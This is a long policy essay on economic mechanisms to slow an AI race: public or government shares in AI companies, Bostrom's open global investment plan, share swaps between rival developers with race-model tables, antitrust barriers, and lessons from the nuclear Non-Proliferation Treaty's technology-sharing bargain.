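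The conflict already exists to some degree, because the federal government takes 21% of companies' taxable profits and so gains from their success without owning shares. A 5% stake would strengthen that interest only moderately. But the tax treats all companies alike, whereas a government that held shares in only some developers would have a reason to favor them. Amodei has proposed that testing include safeguards against political favoritism, which would be harder to guarantee if the government owned part of the companies it tested.

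The report that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5% stake appeared within days of Washington delaying the company's GPT-5.6 model. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) noted a possible regulatory conflict, since the White House was deciding when OpenAI could release its strongest models while considering a stake that would gain value if those models succeeded.

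Some critics think the companies want protection. The Financial Times, quoted in Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In*, wrote that the offer was meant to "secure good relations with the administration and address political blowback". Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit.

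The timing fits this suspicion but does not prove it, since Altman had been pressing the idea on the administration well before the delay and OpenAI had published its version in April. Such a bargain could still appeal to shareholders. If they gave away 5% of the company, they would break even if friendlier treatment raised its value by about 5.3%, but if they gave away half, they would need its value to double. OpenAI's directors are also in an awkward position, because their natural justification to investors for so large a gift is that the government's goodwill is worth having.

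Another worry is that the government would rescue companies in which it held shares. OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026 and xAI had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), which argued that a stake in such companies would amount to a bailout. That description fits a purchase of shares better than a donation, which would not itself give a company any money. But ownership could make a later rescue more likely. *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* (Kimball, 2026) objects that Sanders's plan would give the government a reason to make sure the companies never failed. The bill says that the fund's money may not be used to bail out AI companies, but Congress could still pay for a rescue with other money.

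In an AI race, the most harmful effect of a public stake could be that it leads companies to expect a rescue. Companies that expect one bear less of the loss from a failed gamble, and a safety rule that threatens their survival also threatens public wealth.

### The case for public shares

Supporters mostly argue from fairness. Sanders says AI companies built their models from humanity's knowledge and the creative work of millions of people, so the public is entitled to part of the result. He compares the plan to Alaska's state fund, which holds more than $89 billion and paid each resident $1,000 in 2025. Altman has argued that a financial interest in OpenAI is the best way for the public to share in the gains from AI.

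Cameron replies that Silicon Valley companies are very different from the industries that usually pay for such funds. Alaska and Norway invested their oil income across many industries and countries, so a bad year for oil does limited damage to the savings. A fund that received only AI shares would fall with the AI industry. Sanders points out that the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government, which is right in that the government would have paid nothing for the shares. But a fall would still hurt people who depended on the yearly payment.

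Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of government stakes overlook their "civic dividends", or benefits to public life beyond the money. This is the strongest reply to the worry about lax regulation, because an owner with votes can learn about a company's plans and object to them before any law exists. The argument applies to Sanders's fund, which would have votes and a duty to consider public safety, but much less to a small donated stake meant mainly to pay a return.

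In July, Tilo (2026) reported in *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* on a poll that found most Americans wanted AI companies to hand over half their stock. According to Axios, some industry leaders hope that sharing the wealth would improve AI's image. Amodei rejects the idea that AI has a marketing problem and says people worry because the risks are real. If he is right, a company that won public goodwill by offering shares could weaken the political pressure for safety rules without reducing the danger.

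Giving the shares to individuals could reduce the government's conflict between owning companies and regulating them. Cannon (2026), in *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout*, proposes accounts that would give adults a stake in technology stocks, and Anthropic's investment accounts are similar. The government would have less reason to favor particular companies because it would not be a shareholder. But it would also give up votes it might have used to slow all the companies at once, and millions of account holders would have a financial reason to oppose rules that lowered share prices.

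## Giving rivals a stake in whoever wins

Public shares would pay citizens, and a windfall clause would pay charities or the world at large. A company or country that lost the race would get only its part of what everyone received. Other proposals would pay the losing competitors directly, usually by letting them own part of the winner. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists dividing windfalls between companies as one way to calm a race inside the United States without heavy government intervention.

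### Open global investment

Bostrom, the philosopher who first suggested a windfall clause, sets out the most detailed plan for states in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). He would leave AGI to one or more companies that sell shares to investors worldwide and obey the safety rules of their home country. Individuals, pension funds, charities and foreign governments could buy shares, including governments the home country regards as strategic rivals. In the main example, a single American company might let investors from any one country own up to about 20%.

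Anyone might buy ordinary shares with one vote each, while shares with 10 or 1,000 votes might go only to founders and to citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI. The United States could also offer other countries the right to buy high-vote shares in exchange for, say, help restricting exports of AI chips. Restricting who can buy these shares is the only part of the plan that makes a reward depend on what a country does, since anyone can buy a share of the profits, even if their country is racing.

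The home government would keep most of its ordinary powers. It could block a product, vet staff, tax profits, and halt work on more advanced models until the company met the government's safety standards. But it would promise not to nationalize the company, impose special punitive taxes on it, or force foreigners to sell their shares.

Foreign investors would need a reason to believe this promise. Bostrom relies mainly on property law, which courts have long applied. The US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property, whereas Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law. The company could also put data centers in several countries, so that no single government could seize them all. A more exotic safeguard would give cryptographic keys to a group of countries and shut the data centers down if enough of those countries, perhaps two thirds,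 stopped sending approval, so that no country could stop the company alone.

### What foreign shareholders would still fear

Bostrom argues that shares in the American company would give rival states a peaceful alternative to racing or sabotage. Their political and business elites might own shares personally, and would lose money if their government attacked the company. Suppose the winner gets 100 and the loser gets nothing. If a rival country's investors own 20% of the American company, an American victory brings them 20, so the difference between winning and losing falls from 100 to 80 for that country.

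The American side has no similar reason to relax unless the rival's companies sell shares to Americans. Its investors receive 80 if their company wins and nothing if it loses. In the race model, only the ratio between these payoffs matters, and it hasn't changed, so the American side competes just as hard as before.

Bostrom doesn't expect the shares to end a race between great powers under present conditions, though they might make rivals somewhat less hurried. The main obstacle is military, because a home government that feared for its security could forbid the export of the best systems. A rival state might then collect dividends from a technology it was not allowed to use. In Bostrom's view, a rival might still step back if racing clearly carried an extreme risk of catastrophe, or if the American lead was so large that competing was futile. In those cases the rival would be acting mainly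 out of fear or hopelessness, and the shares would make the decision easier to accept.

Rivals would also have to pay for their shares. A 20% stake in a company valued at $1 trillion costs $200 billion, and if the company issues new shares to sell to them, it can spend that money on chips. The single-company version would speed up the leader on purpose. Governments would subsidize the company, obstruct its competitors and let it buy them up, hoping that a long lead would give it time to pause when its systems became dangerous. Economics offers some support for this. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), the political scientist Wioletta Dziuda, who helped build one of the newer race models, favors limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so they have resources for both safety and capability. A rival state may see the same policy as an American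 attempt to get permanently ahead.

### Objections to the plan

*Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* collects several objections and Bostrom's replies. In one, the commentator Wei Dai argues that the plan would reward the founders and early investors of AI companies for making a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom replies that it might be wrong to punish people afterwards for following existing incentives, and that the plan allows for higher taxes as long as they stay well below 100%. This reply addresses fairness, but Dai's objection is also about incentives. Someone deciding today whether to fund another frontier developer would learn that governments intend to protect the shares however risky the work turns out to be.

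Other critics doubt that investors' rights would be secure. China limits foreign investment and closely controls its companies, and even the United States may be unable to bind itself. Bostrom answers that this makes the plan less likely to happen, but not less desirable, and that strong demand for American bonds shows that investors still trust the country to keep its financial promises. But bonds are a weak comparison, because a bondholder has no claim on a technology that might decide a war, and a rival state would need its shares to be safe in the kind of crisis that tempts governments to freeze foreign assets.

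Critics also point out that the plan does not build towards a pause. Bostrom accepts this and says that a pause would need a different proposal.

### How a share swap works

Competing developers could swap shares instead of selling them to the world. If the owners of two firms personally swap 20% of their shares and the prize is 100, the winner's owners keep 80 and the loser's owners get 20, so the gap between them falls from 100 to 60. If the companies hold each other's shares instead, part of every payment flows back to the company that made it, and the owners end up with about 83 and 17.

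The table shows the race model's results for swaps of different sizes. It assumes that a loser would get nothing without a swap, that the leader is ahead by 0.25, and that managers act in their owners' financial interest.

| Shares swapped | Winner's owners get | Loser's owners get | Gap | Leader's safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 90 | 10 | 80 | 0.28 |
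| 20% | 80 | 20 | 60 | 0.33 |
| 30% | 70 | 30 | 40 | 0.44 |
| 40% | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1.00 |

Small swaps achieve little here, and most of the improvement comes as the two companies approach equal ownership, when they have nearly merged.

Gan does not model share swaps, but the formulas extend to them. Suppose each of the three groups of owners gives a sixth of its company to each of the other two. Each group then gets a sixth of the prize whoever wins, and only the other half of the prize is still at stake. That reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% to roughly 49%, the same as if the winner had to divide half the prize equally among all three companies.

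If each group owned a third of every company, the risk under the formulas would fall to 6%, the same as under the common rule. These owners don't care which company wins. They also get only a third of the benefit when one company finishes sooner, yet a catastrophe would wipe out their holdings in all three. A windfall clause that pays charities cannot give a company's owners this reason to care about the danger to its competitors. A merger that leaves two separately owned companies in the race lowers the risk much less, and Gan puts it at 53% in that case.

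A swap also avoids a problem with other promises in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where making a rival's progress less harmful to a firm can make racing together more attractive. While two firms advance side by side, each group of owners gives up as much through the swap as it receives, so racing together is no more profitable than before, while pulling ahead becomes less profitable. In the earlier example, where α is 2 and β is 1, a firm's progress normally raises its owners' income at a rate of 2. With a 20% swap, that rate is initially only 1.4 for a firm that breaks away from a tie, because its progress also hurts the company in which its owners hold 20%.

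### What a swap rewards

A share swap is an unconditional pledge, since it pays the loser whether the loser was careful or reckless and does not require anyone to slow down. It does make losing a race that ends safely more attractive, because the loser's shares are worth something only if the winner avoids a disaster.

In the invented example, two companies each choose to race or be careful. If they swap no shares, racing adds 14 to a company's average winnings whatever its rival does. Swapping 20% of their shares cuts that gain to 4.4, so racing is still the better choice. Being careful becomes the better choice only when they swap more than about 29%.

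The companies could instead hand the shares to a trustee, who would release them to a company only if an inspector found that it had been careful. A stake of about 22% would then be enough, since a company that raced would lose its claim on the other.

Share swaps are awkward when the companies differ in value. Suppose the leader is worth $900 billion and the laggard $300 billion. If each gives the other $60 billion in shares, the laggard's owners give up 20% of their company for less than 7% of the leader. If the leader won, they would get only that small share of the gains, although they most need a reason to stop chasing. Swapping 20% for 20% would solve this, but the leader's shareholders would give up stock worth $120 billion more than they received. They would accept only if they thought the extra safety was worth it.

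### Why managers might race anyway

Managers, not owners, oversee the training of models, and a manager paid in the company's own shares may gain nothing from a competitor's win, even if the company's owners also hold shares in that competitor. Share swaps between the companies work better because a manager's shares then rise a little when the rival wins. A board that wanted a stronger effect could pay its executives partly in rivals' stock, though few boards would want to justify that to their other shareholders.

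Managers may also race for reasons other than money, such as distrust of a rival's precautions. A stake in the rival could ease that distrust if it came with a right to inspect those precautions. But an inspector from a competing company would also learn trade secrets that could speed up that company's own work.

### The airline study

The closest evidence on whether shared ownership softens rivalry comes from airlines. The same large investment funds own shares in competing American carriers. In *Anti-Competitive Effects Of Common Ownership*, Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2017) examined whether ticket prices on a route rose when the owners of the airlines flying it overlapped more.

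Their measure of concentration combines the airlines' market shares with the overlap in their ownership. Two airlines that each carry half of a route's passengers score 5,000 if their owners are entirely separate and 10,000, the same as a monopoly, if their owners are identical. Counting common ownership raised concentration by ten times the increase that American competition authorities presume is likely to give companies market power.

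Prices rose on routes where this measure rose. The widely quoted estimate is that fares were 3% to 7% higher than they would have been under separate ownership. Airlines' owners might have changed for reasons connected with fares, so the economists ran another test using only the ownership changes caused when two large asset managers combined. The correlation remained, and the *Journal of Finance* published the study in 2018 as *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*. Tecu (2021), in *"Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership" at Seven Years*, described it as potentially the first empirical evidence that this very common pattern of ownership reduced competition. *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry* (2022), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, called the original paper highly influential and provocative.

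Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) later challenged the study in the same journal. In *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*, they argued that the correlation came from the market shares used to calculate the measure, not from who owned the airlines. If they are right, the study mostly found a link between fares and market shares that was already known. The study's result also depended on how one measured investors' control.

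Azar and colleagues responded in *A Refutation of 'Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects'*. Their critics had relied on a placebo test, a version of the measure meant to hold market shares fixed while removing the real ownership data. Azar and colleagues argue that the placebo instead moved strongly in the opposite direction to actual market shares, because airlines enter and leave routes and the data have gaps. They therefore stand by their original work, and the question remains open.

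Another criticism is that common owners may change nothing if their wish for gentler competition doesn't reach managers. A paper on the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) website notes that this would normally have to happen through managers' pay.

Even if the original study is right, it only modestly supports a share swap. Airline managers can let fares rise by a few percent with little personal sacrifice and reverse the decision next month. An AI company that holds back in a race could give up the largest prize in business for good. But an AI catastrophe would destroy investors' whole portfolios, so widely diversified owners have a stronger reason to want restraint from AI companies than high fares from airlines.

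### Who already owns part of a rival

Large technology companies already own stakes in AI developers they compete with. The clearest case is Microsoft, which owns 27% of OpenAI and also builds its own models. Google, whose Gemini models compete with Anthropic's Claude, owned 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, according to court filings, with no voting rights or board seat. Amazon is also a major Anthropic shareholder.

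These stakes are one-sided. If OpenAI wins a prize of 100, Microsoft receives 27, but if Microsoft wins, OpenAI's other owners receive nothing. The arrangement gives Microsoft some reason to accept an OpenAI victory, but gives OpenAI no reason to accept a Microsoft one.

Microsoft's behavior suggests that even its stake in OpenAI gives it only a weak reason to hold back. Until October 2025, its contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI independently. The restructuring agreement lifted that restriction, and within two weeks Microsoft announced a team to work on superintelligence while still holding its 27% stake. The contractual ban seems to have restrained Microsoft more than the stake did.

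Many financial investors own stakes in several developers. *OpenAI and Anthropic May Be Rivals, but Investors Aren't Picking Sides*, a 2026 article, counts about 30 hedge funds, private equity firms and wealth managers that had invested in both companies, along with angel and venture capital investors. Several had also backed xAI. An investor with equal stakes in every leading developer has no financial reason to prefer one winner to another, and should welcome a slower and safer race. But an expert quoted in the article pointed out that each investor owns too little of a company to have much influence over its direction.

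Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* argues that cross-holdings have already weakened competition in AI. Drawing on a January 2025 FTC staff report, it describes deals in which cloud companies receive shares in AI developers in return for computing power. These deals tie the most promising developers to firms they might otherwise displace, and make it harder for independent laboratories to compete. Weaker competition need not slow development, and the deals may well have sped it up by giving developers the computing power they need to train larger models. No developer is publicly known to have delayed a model because it, or its investors, owned part of a competitor.

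### The obstacle in competition law

A share swap helps with safety only if it makes the companies compete less fiercely, which is what competition law exists to prevent. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the Clayton Act prohibits buying even part of a competitor's stock if the purchase may substantially lessen competition. The Clayton Act exempts shares bought solely as an investment, but companies that swapped shares in order to race less would have trouble using that exemption.

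The rivals could argue that less competition would make the public safer. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978, when an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Court held that companies cannot justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful, and left that judgment to Congress.

The effects of shared ownership are also hard to limit to safety. Gan distinguishes rules on safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, and lawmakers could allow the first and still ban the second. But a company that owns 20% of its rival has a reason to compete less hard with it in every respect, including on price. If the airline study is right, customers would pay for some of the added safety through higher prices.

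The law can discourage companies from cooperating well before anyone sues them. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) counts legal barriers among the main obstacles to safer development, and Lawfare reports that AI laboratories fear scrutiny from the Justice Department or the FTC if they cooperate on safety. A share swap would probably attract more scrutiny than shared safety research, especially while critics are asking regulators to undo existing stakes.

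Bostrom suggests that the US government could waive antitrust enforcement so that a single favored company could buy its competitors. A federal waiver would not be enough on its own, because state governments and private parties can also sue under US antitrust law, and other countries have their own competition laws. Secure protection would require an act of Congress.

Companies could reduce the legal risk by using non-voting shares, refusing board seats and keeping their business plans private, but they would lose the chance to check each other's precautions. If the shares were conditional on restraint, the companies would have to agree on what each of them may build and how fast, which a court could more easily treat as an agreement not to compete.

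## Sharing technology in return for restraint: the nuclear bargain

Governments have already tried to secure restraint by sharing technology, on a far larger scale than anyone has attempted in AI. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968, most of the world's countries promised not to build nuclear weapons and gained a right to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries have the means to build nuclear weapons but only nine have them, according to Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution*, which compares the treaty with a possible deal on AI. Scholars disagree about whether sharing the technology reduced or increased the number of nuclear-armed countries.

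### From Atoms for Peace to the treaty

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower gave his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations, and the United States began supplying other countries with research reactors, equipment and training. Iran, then an American ally, received a reactor in the 1960s. Recipients promised to use the help peacefully but did not have to renounce nuclear weapons.

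The treaty grew out of talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, which agreed by the end of 1966 to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to countries that lacked it. Their draft gave those countries little in return. Many objected to a permanent division between the five countries that could keep the bomb (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) and everyone else. The superpowers could not ignore them, because American intelligence had judged in 1958 that several of the objectors could build a bomb within a decade. The superpowers began revising the text in the second half of 1967.

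Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty commits all members to "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses. Article III requires members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which also gives technical aid. The treaty's five nuclear-armed members promised to work towards disarmament but set no deadline.

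Article IV does not oblige any particular supplier to build any particular reactor. Dane Swango argued in 2014 that the United States never committed itself to helping countries because they had renounced the bomb, and that it was willing to share technology with some that stayed outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise was essential to winning over the countries that had to give something up. These positions are compatible, since a promise can help persuade countries to join a treaty without binding anyone tightly.

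After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, most major suppliers began to require recipients of civilian nuclear technology to join non-proliferation agreements. Rebecca Davis Gibbons found in *Supply to Deny* (2020) that the prospect of this technology persuaded some countries to join the NPT. From 1978 the United States exported only to countries that accepted inspections at all their nuclear sites, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, adopted the same rule in 1992 (Miller, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, 2017).

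American law still requires a framework agreement, which Congress reviews, before the country exports reactors or their fuel. It also sets criteria for ending cooperation, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2026). But governments make exceptions. India has never joined the NPT, yet the United States made an agreement with it that, according to NTI's *US Nuclear Cooperation*, worked around the spirit of the 1978 rules. Each such exception gives other countries reason to think they may be able to get the benefit without the restraint.

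### Whether civilian help spread the bomb

Civilian nuclear assistance makes a bomb cheaper to build. It trains physicists and engineers, and power reactors produce plutonium as a by-product. A country can use that plutonium in a bomb if it also has a reprocessing plant to separate it from the spent fuel.

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programs and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats. The link held even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors.

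Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow reached a similar result for the IAEA in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014). Countries that received the agency's technical aid on the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to handling spent fuel, were more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. This is awkward for the treaty because the IAEA also inspects the treaty's members.

Neither result proves that civilian nuclear help caused the weapons programs. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to collect civilian technology first, in which case the help would precede the weapons program without prompting it. Still, India's test shows that a country can turn civilian help to military use, whatever its original intentions.

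Miller looked at nuclear power programs instead of agreements, and found no clear link with weapons. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries inherited or began building at least one power reactor and never pursued a bomb. Seventeen countries have pursued a bomb since 1954, when the first power reactor began supplying a grid. Only five of them had a power program before they started pursuing a bomb, and only Argentina had a power reactor running. The table gives the yearly chance that a country would start a weapons program between 1954 and 2000. Each observation is one country in one year.

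| Country's situation | Observations | Yearly chance of starting a weapons program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% |
| Neither | 5,418 | 0.20% |

On the broader definition, countries with power programs were about two and a half times as likely as others to start work on a bomb. But the 0.51% rate amounts to only four cases out of 780, and one of them is Iran, which had suspended work on its reactor when its weapons program began.

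Countries with power programs also tend to be richer and more industrialized, which itself makes a bomb easier to build. Miller ran nine statistical models, most of which adjusted for such differences. He could not distinguish the effect of a power program from zero in any of them, and in seven the estimated effect was fewer weapons programs. When he used the broad definition and adjusted for wealth and industry, a power program raised the estimated odds of starting a weapons program by 40%, while industrial capacity multiplied them by about seven. So few countries have sought a bomb that these data cannot rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

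Power programs did not give countries much advantage in finishing a bomb either. Of the nine countries that had a power program when their weapons effort ended or at the latest count, four finished a bomb, compared with three of the eight without a power program.

Part of the disagreement with Fuhrmann comes from what each study counts. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. Such a country may gain skills without coming to depend on foreign fuel, while a country with working reactors gains both and so has more to lose by breaking its commitments. This difference does not fully reconcile the studies, because Fuhrmann also found a link when he looked at power agreements separately.

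### Benefits, inspections, alliances and sanctions

The countries that gave up the bomb also faced inspectors, relied on allies and risked punishment, so no one can tell from the small number of nuclear-armed states how much the shared technology contributed to restraint.

Nuclear power programs make a secret bomb project easier to notice, because they bring foreign suppliers, inspectors and large visible sites. Miller examined 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries that were pursuing nuclear weapons. The assessments underestimated progress 15% of the time if the country had a power program and 52% of the time if it did not. Assessments of countries with power programs were no more accurate overall, because they overestimated progress much more often. Countries with power programs also faced American sanctions in 29% of the years in which they pursued a bomb, compared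 with 9% for countries without one.

A country that depends on imported fuel also suffers more from sanctions. Taiwan and South Korea both started weapons programs and then, in the 1970s, began building power reactors with American help. At a 1977 meeting on American demands, most of the Taiwanese officials present said Taiwan had to accept them, because nuclear plants would soon supply half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea faced similar threats from the United States and Canada. Taiwan and South Korea both gave up their weapons programs in the late 1970s.

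In these cases, Washington used the benefit mainly by threatening to withdraw it. The United States also warned both governments that they might lose its military protection and foreign aid, and Miller gives those warnings a key role. Japan, which has a large nuclear industry and no bomb, also has an American security guarantee and a public strongly opposed to nuclear weapons.

Dependence can develop without a threat, as it did in Sweden. The country planned its civilian nuclear program partly to produce plutonium for weapons, but by 1963 its officials had concluded that reactors running on enriched American uranium made more financial sense. The United States kept the uranium's price low to encourage that choice, which also brought American inspections.

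All four countries were allies or friends of the United States, so Miller treats them as easy cases for his argument. They are weak evidence of whether a rival would let itself become dependent. Even among countries with power programs, the pressure sometimes failed. The United States did not threaten France with sanctions, and South Africa's leaders believed that giving up the bomb would not end sanctions that also targeted apartheid.

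According to Stafford and Trager, Fuhrmann's study found that countries that had joined the treaty were less likely to start a weapons program. But countries with no interest in a bomb had the least to lose by joining, so some members would have held back anyway. The evidence is better for an ongoing benefit that the supplier can stop than for a gift with no further conditions.

### Why a leader may not pay once it has won

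A leader in a technology race might offer the laggard money to stay out. If the leader pays at once, the laggard can take the money and race anyway. If the leader promises to pay after it wins, the laggard must first give up its own chance of winning, and will have nothing left to threaten the leader with when the payment is due. In this commitment problem, both sides would gain from the deal, but one will later do better by breaking it, and nobody will be able to stop it.

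If the prize is worth 100 and the laggard has a 24% chance of winning it, racing is worth 24 to the laggard, leaving aside costs and the danger of a disaster. The leader's promise to pay 30 after winning is worth more than that only if the laggard believes the leader is more than 80% likely to pay. The leader could offer more, but a larger debt would give it a stronger reason not to pay.

In the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognised nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament. More than fifty years after the treaty took effect, all five still have nuclear weapons. Countries that had renounced the bomb had little left to bargain with, short of leaving the treaty.

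Ukraine fared much worse. In 1994 it agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in return for reactor fuel and assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukraine might never have been able to use the weapons, but it had no way to enforce the assurances it received for giving them up.

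Paying in installments lets the laggard start racing again as soon as the leader misses a payment, but the leader pulls further ahead while the laggard holds back. Suppose the laggard is two steps behind, the leader gains one step a year, and any laggard four steps behind would give up even without payment. The leader pays at the end of each year in which the laggard has held back.

By the end of the second year the laggard would be four steps behind, so the leader would have no reason to pay. The laggard can foresee this, so it will race in the second year. Knowing that, the leader will not pay at the end of the first year, because the payment would not lead to any further restraint. The laggard therefore has no reason to hold back even in the first year.

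Stafford and Trager find that money deals can unravel in this way when discoveries come quickly. If progress is slow and uncertain, the laggard can expect many payments before they stop, so a money deal may last. Money sometimes works even where sharing technology does not.

### How shared technology can hold a deal together

Sharing technology can prevent the unraveling because it keeps the laggard from falling further behind. In Stafford and Trager's model, two states choose each round whether to do AI research. Research costs money and may produce a discovery. Either state's research may also cause an accident that harms both. Any discovery that advances the frontier might be "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race, but nobody knows beforehand how many discoveries that will take.

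Ordinary discoveries are useful before the breakthrough. If only one state has a discovery, it gets the full value in every round. If two states have it, each gets half. After the breakthrough, the winner gains a fixed amount in every round and the loser suffers a fixed loss.

Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one of its older ones, so the laggard stays the same number of steps behind. If the leader withholds a discovery or the laggard does research, the deal ends for good and they go back to competing.

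If the leader shares each discovery, a laggard that was two steps behind when it signed is still two steps behind ten discoveries later. Its chance of winning a renewed race has not changed, so the leader has as much reason to keep sharing as at the start. Money would have made the laggard richer but left it further behind. Online access to the leader's finished systems would also have left it further behind, because the laggard would not learn how they work.

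This deal avoids the commitment problem by giving the laggard its benefits during the race. The leader stops sharing when it reaches the breakthrough, and the laggard then bears the full loss of being beaten. In exchange, the laggard has already saved research costs, faced fewer accidents and received many useful discoveries. Under a windfall clause, by contrast, the winner owes money only after it has won.

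### Why the gap must be neither too small nor too large

In one of the paper's examples, a state doing research has a 40% chance of a discovery in each round, and each new discovery at the frontier has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough. An ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 a round. After the breakthrough, the winner gains 1 a round and the loser loses 4. Research reduces a state's payoff by 1 a round, and the accidents it causes reduce each state's payoff by 0.25 on average. Each round counts for 5% less than the one before. The table shows how the deal fares when the laggard is one to four discoveries behind, and the laggard's chance of winning an open race under these assumptions.

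| Discoveries behind | Laggard's chance in an open race | Would the laggard keep the deal? | Would the leader keep the deal? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 35% | No | Yes |
| 2 | 24% | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 17% | Yes | No |
| 4 | 12% | Yes | No |

A laggard one step behind has too good a chance of winning to drop out of the race, but a laggard two steps behind gains more from receiving discoveries for free than from racing.

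Sharing a discovery halves what the leader earns from it, which reduces its payoff by 0.45 a round from then on, or about 8.6 in present value. This gives the leader the same incentive to withhold at every distance, but withholding is riskier when the laggard is closer. If the leader withholds when the laggard is two steps behind, the race starts with the laggard three steps behind and holding a 17% chance of winning. Losing would leave the leader worse off by 5 in every later round, so it prefers to keep sharing. If the laggard is already three steps behind, withholding cuts the laggard's chance to 12%, and the leader takes the risk.

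High stakes can therefore make a deal possible. If the penalty for losing is 1 per round instead of 4, the laggard would accept the deal at any distance, but the leader has so little to fear from a race that it never shares.

A large gap leads to a race only in some cases. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without any deal. If accidents are harmful enough compared with the value of discoveries, the leader will share with even a distant laggard to stop it from doing dangerous research. But if ordinary discoveries are very valuable, both states race whatever the size of the gap.

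Under this deal, the laggard holds back and the leader continues at full speed. In the example, the breakthrough takes 25 rounds on average with the deal, and about 23.5 if both states race from a gap of two. Almost all of the safety benefit comes from having one state causing accidents instead of two. A leader with nobody chasing it might also take more care, but the model doesn't include spending on safety.

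The deal can work despite some secrecy. In one extension, the laggard can do research in secret while still receiving discoveries. It may decide against this if the breakthrough is probably far away, because secret research costs money and an accident would expose it. In another, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares one at fixed intervals. That can work too, although the laggard cannot tell a leader that has run out of discoveries to share from one that is cheating. Neither extension covers a race in which both sides can hide their work.

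Stafford and Trager see the same pattern in the history of the NPT. In their account, the nuclear-armed countries agreed to share civilian nuclear technology because several other countries were close to building a bomb, and most countries without a bomb accepted because they were not too close to building one. This history fits the model but tests it only loosely, because a country that built a bomb twenty years after the United States still had a bomb, whereas in the model a state that comes second in the race loses the breakthrough. A non-nuclear country could therefore threaten to build a bomb without needing to catch up with the leader.

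### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

AI resembles nuclear technology in some of the ways that matter for such a deal. Much of the knowledge serves both civilian and military purposes, leading states have technology that others lack, and accidents can harm people across borders. Sharing can also reduce accidents directly. The IAEA advises countries on preventing reactor failures and protecting nuclear fuel from theft, and a similar body could pass on methods for testing and controlling AI.

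Civilian and dangerous uses are much harder to separate in AI than in nuclear power. A country can run ordinary power reactors on imported fuel without having the plants that produce bomb material by enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. Suppliers can therefore offer a reactor and ask the country to forgo those plants. The United States made such agreements with the United Arab Emirates in 2009 and later with Taiwan, according to Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*. The separation is still imperfect, and Fuhrmann concludes that all civilian nuclear help carries some risk of contributing to weapons.

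General-purpose AI has no equivalent of the enrichment plant. The training methods that make a model better at writing software also make it better at breaking into computers, and a state that learns to build a strong scientific assistant has learned much of what it needs to build a more dangerous system. A leader in AI could share only narrow products, such as a tool for reading medical scans, which would be fairly safe to give away.

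But narrow products would not keep a deal going as the model describes. The leader in the model keeps sharing because each discovery it hands over also keeps the laggard close enough to race again. A benefit that brought the laggard no closer to the breakthrough would work like money, and the leader, once far enough ahead, could stop providing it. Knowledge that keeps the laggard close also makes cheating easier, the danger Fuhrmann found in civilian nuclear help. Negotiators would have to find technology useful enough that the laggard could still threaten to race, but not so useful that it could win in secret.

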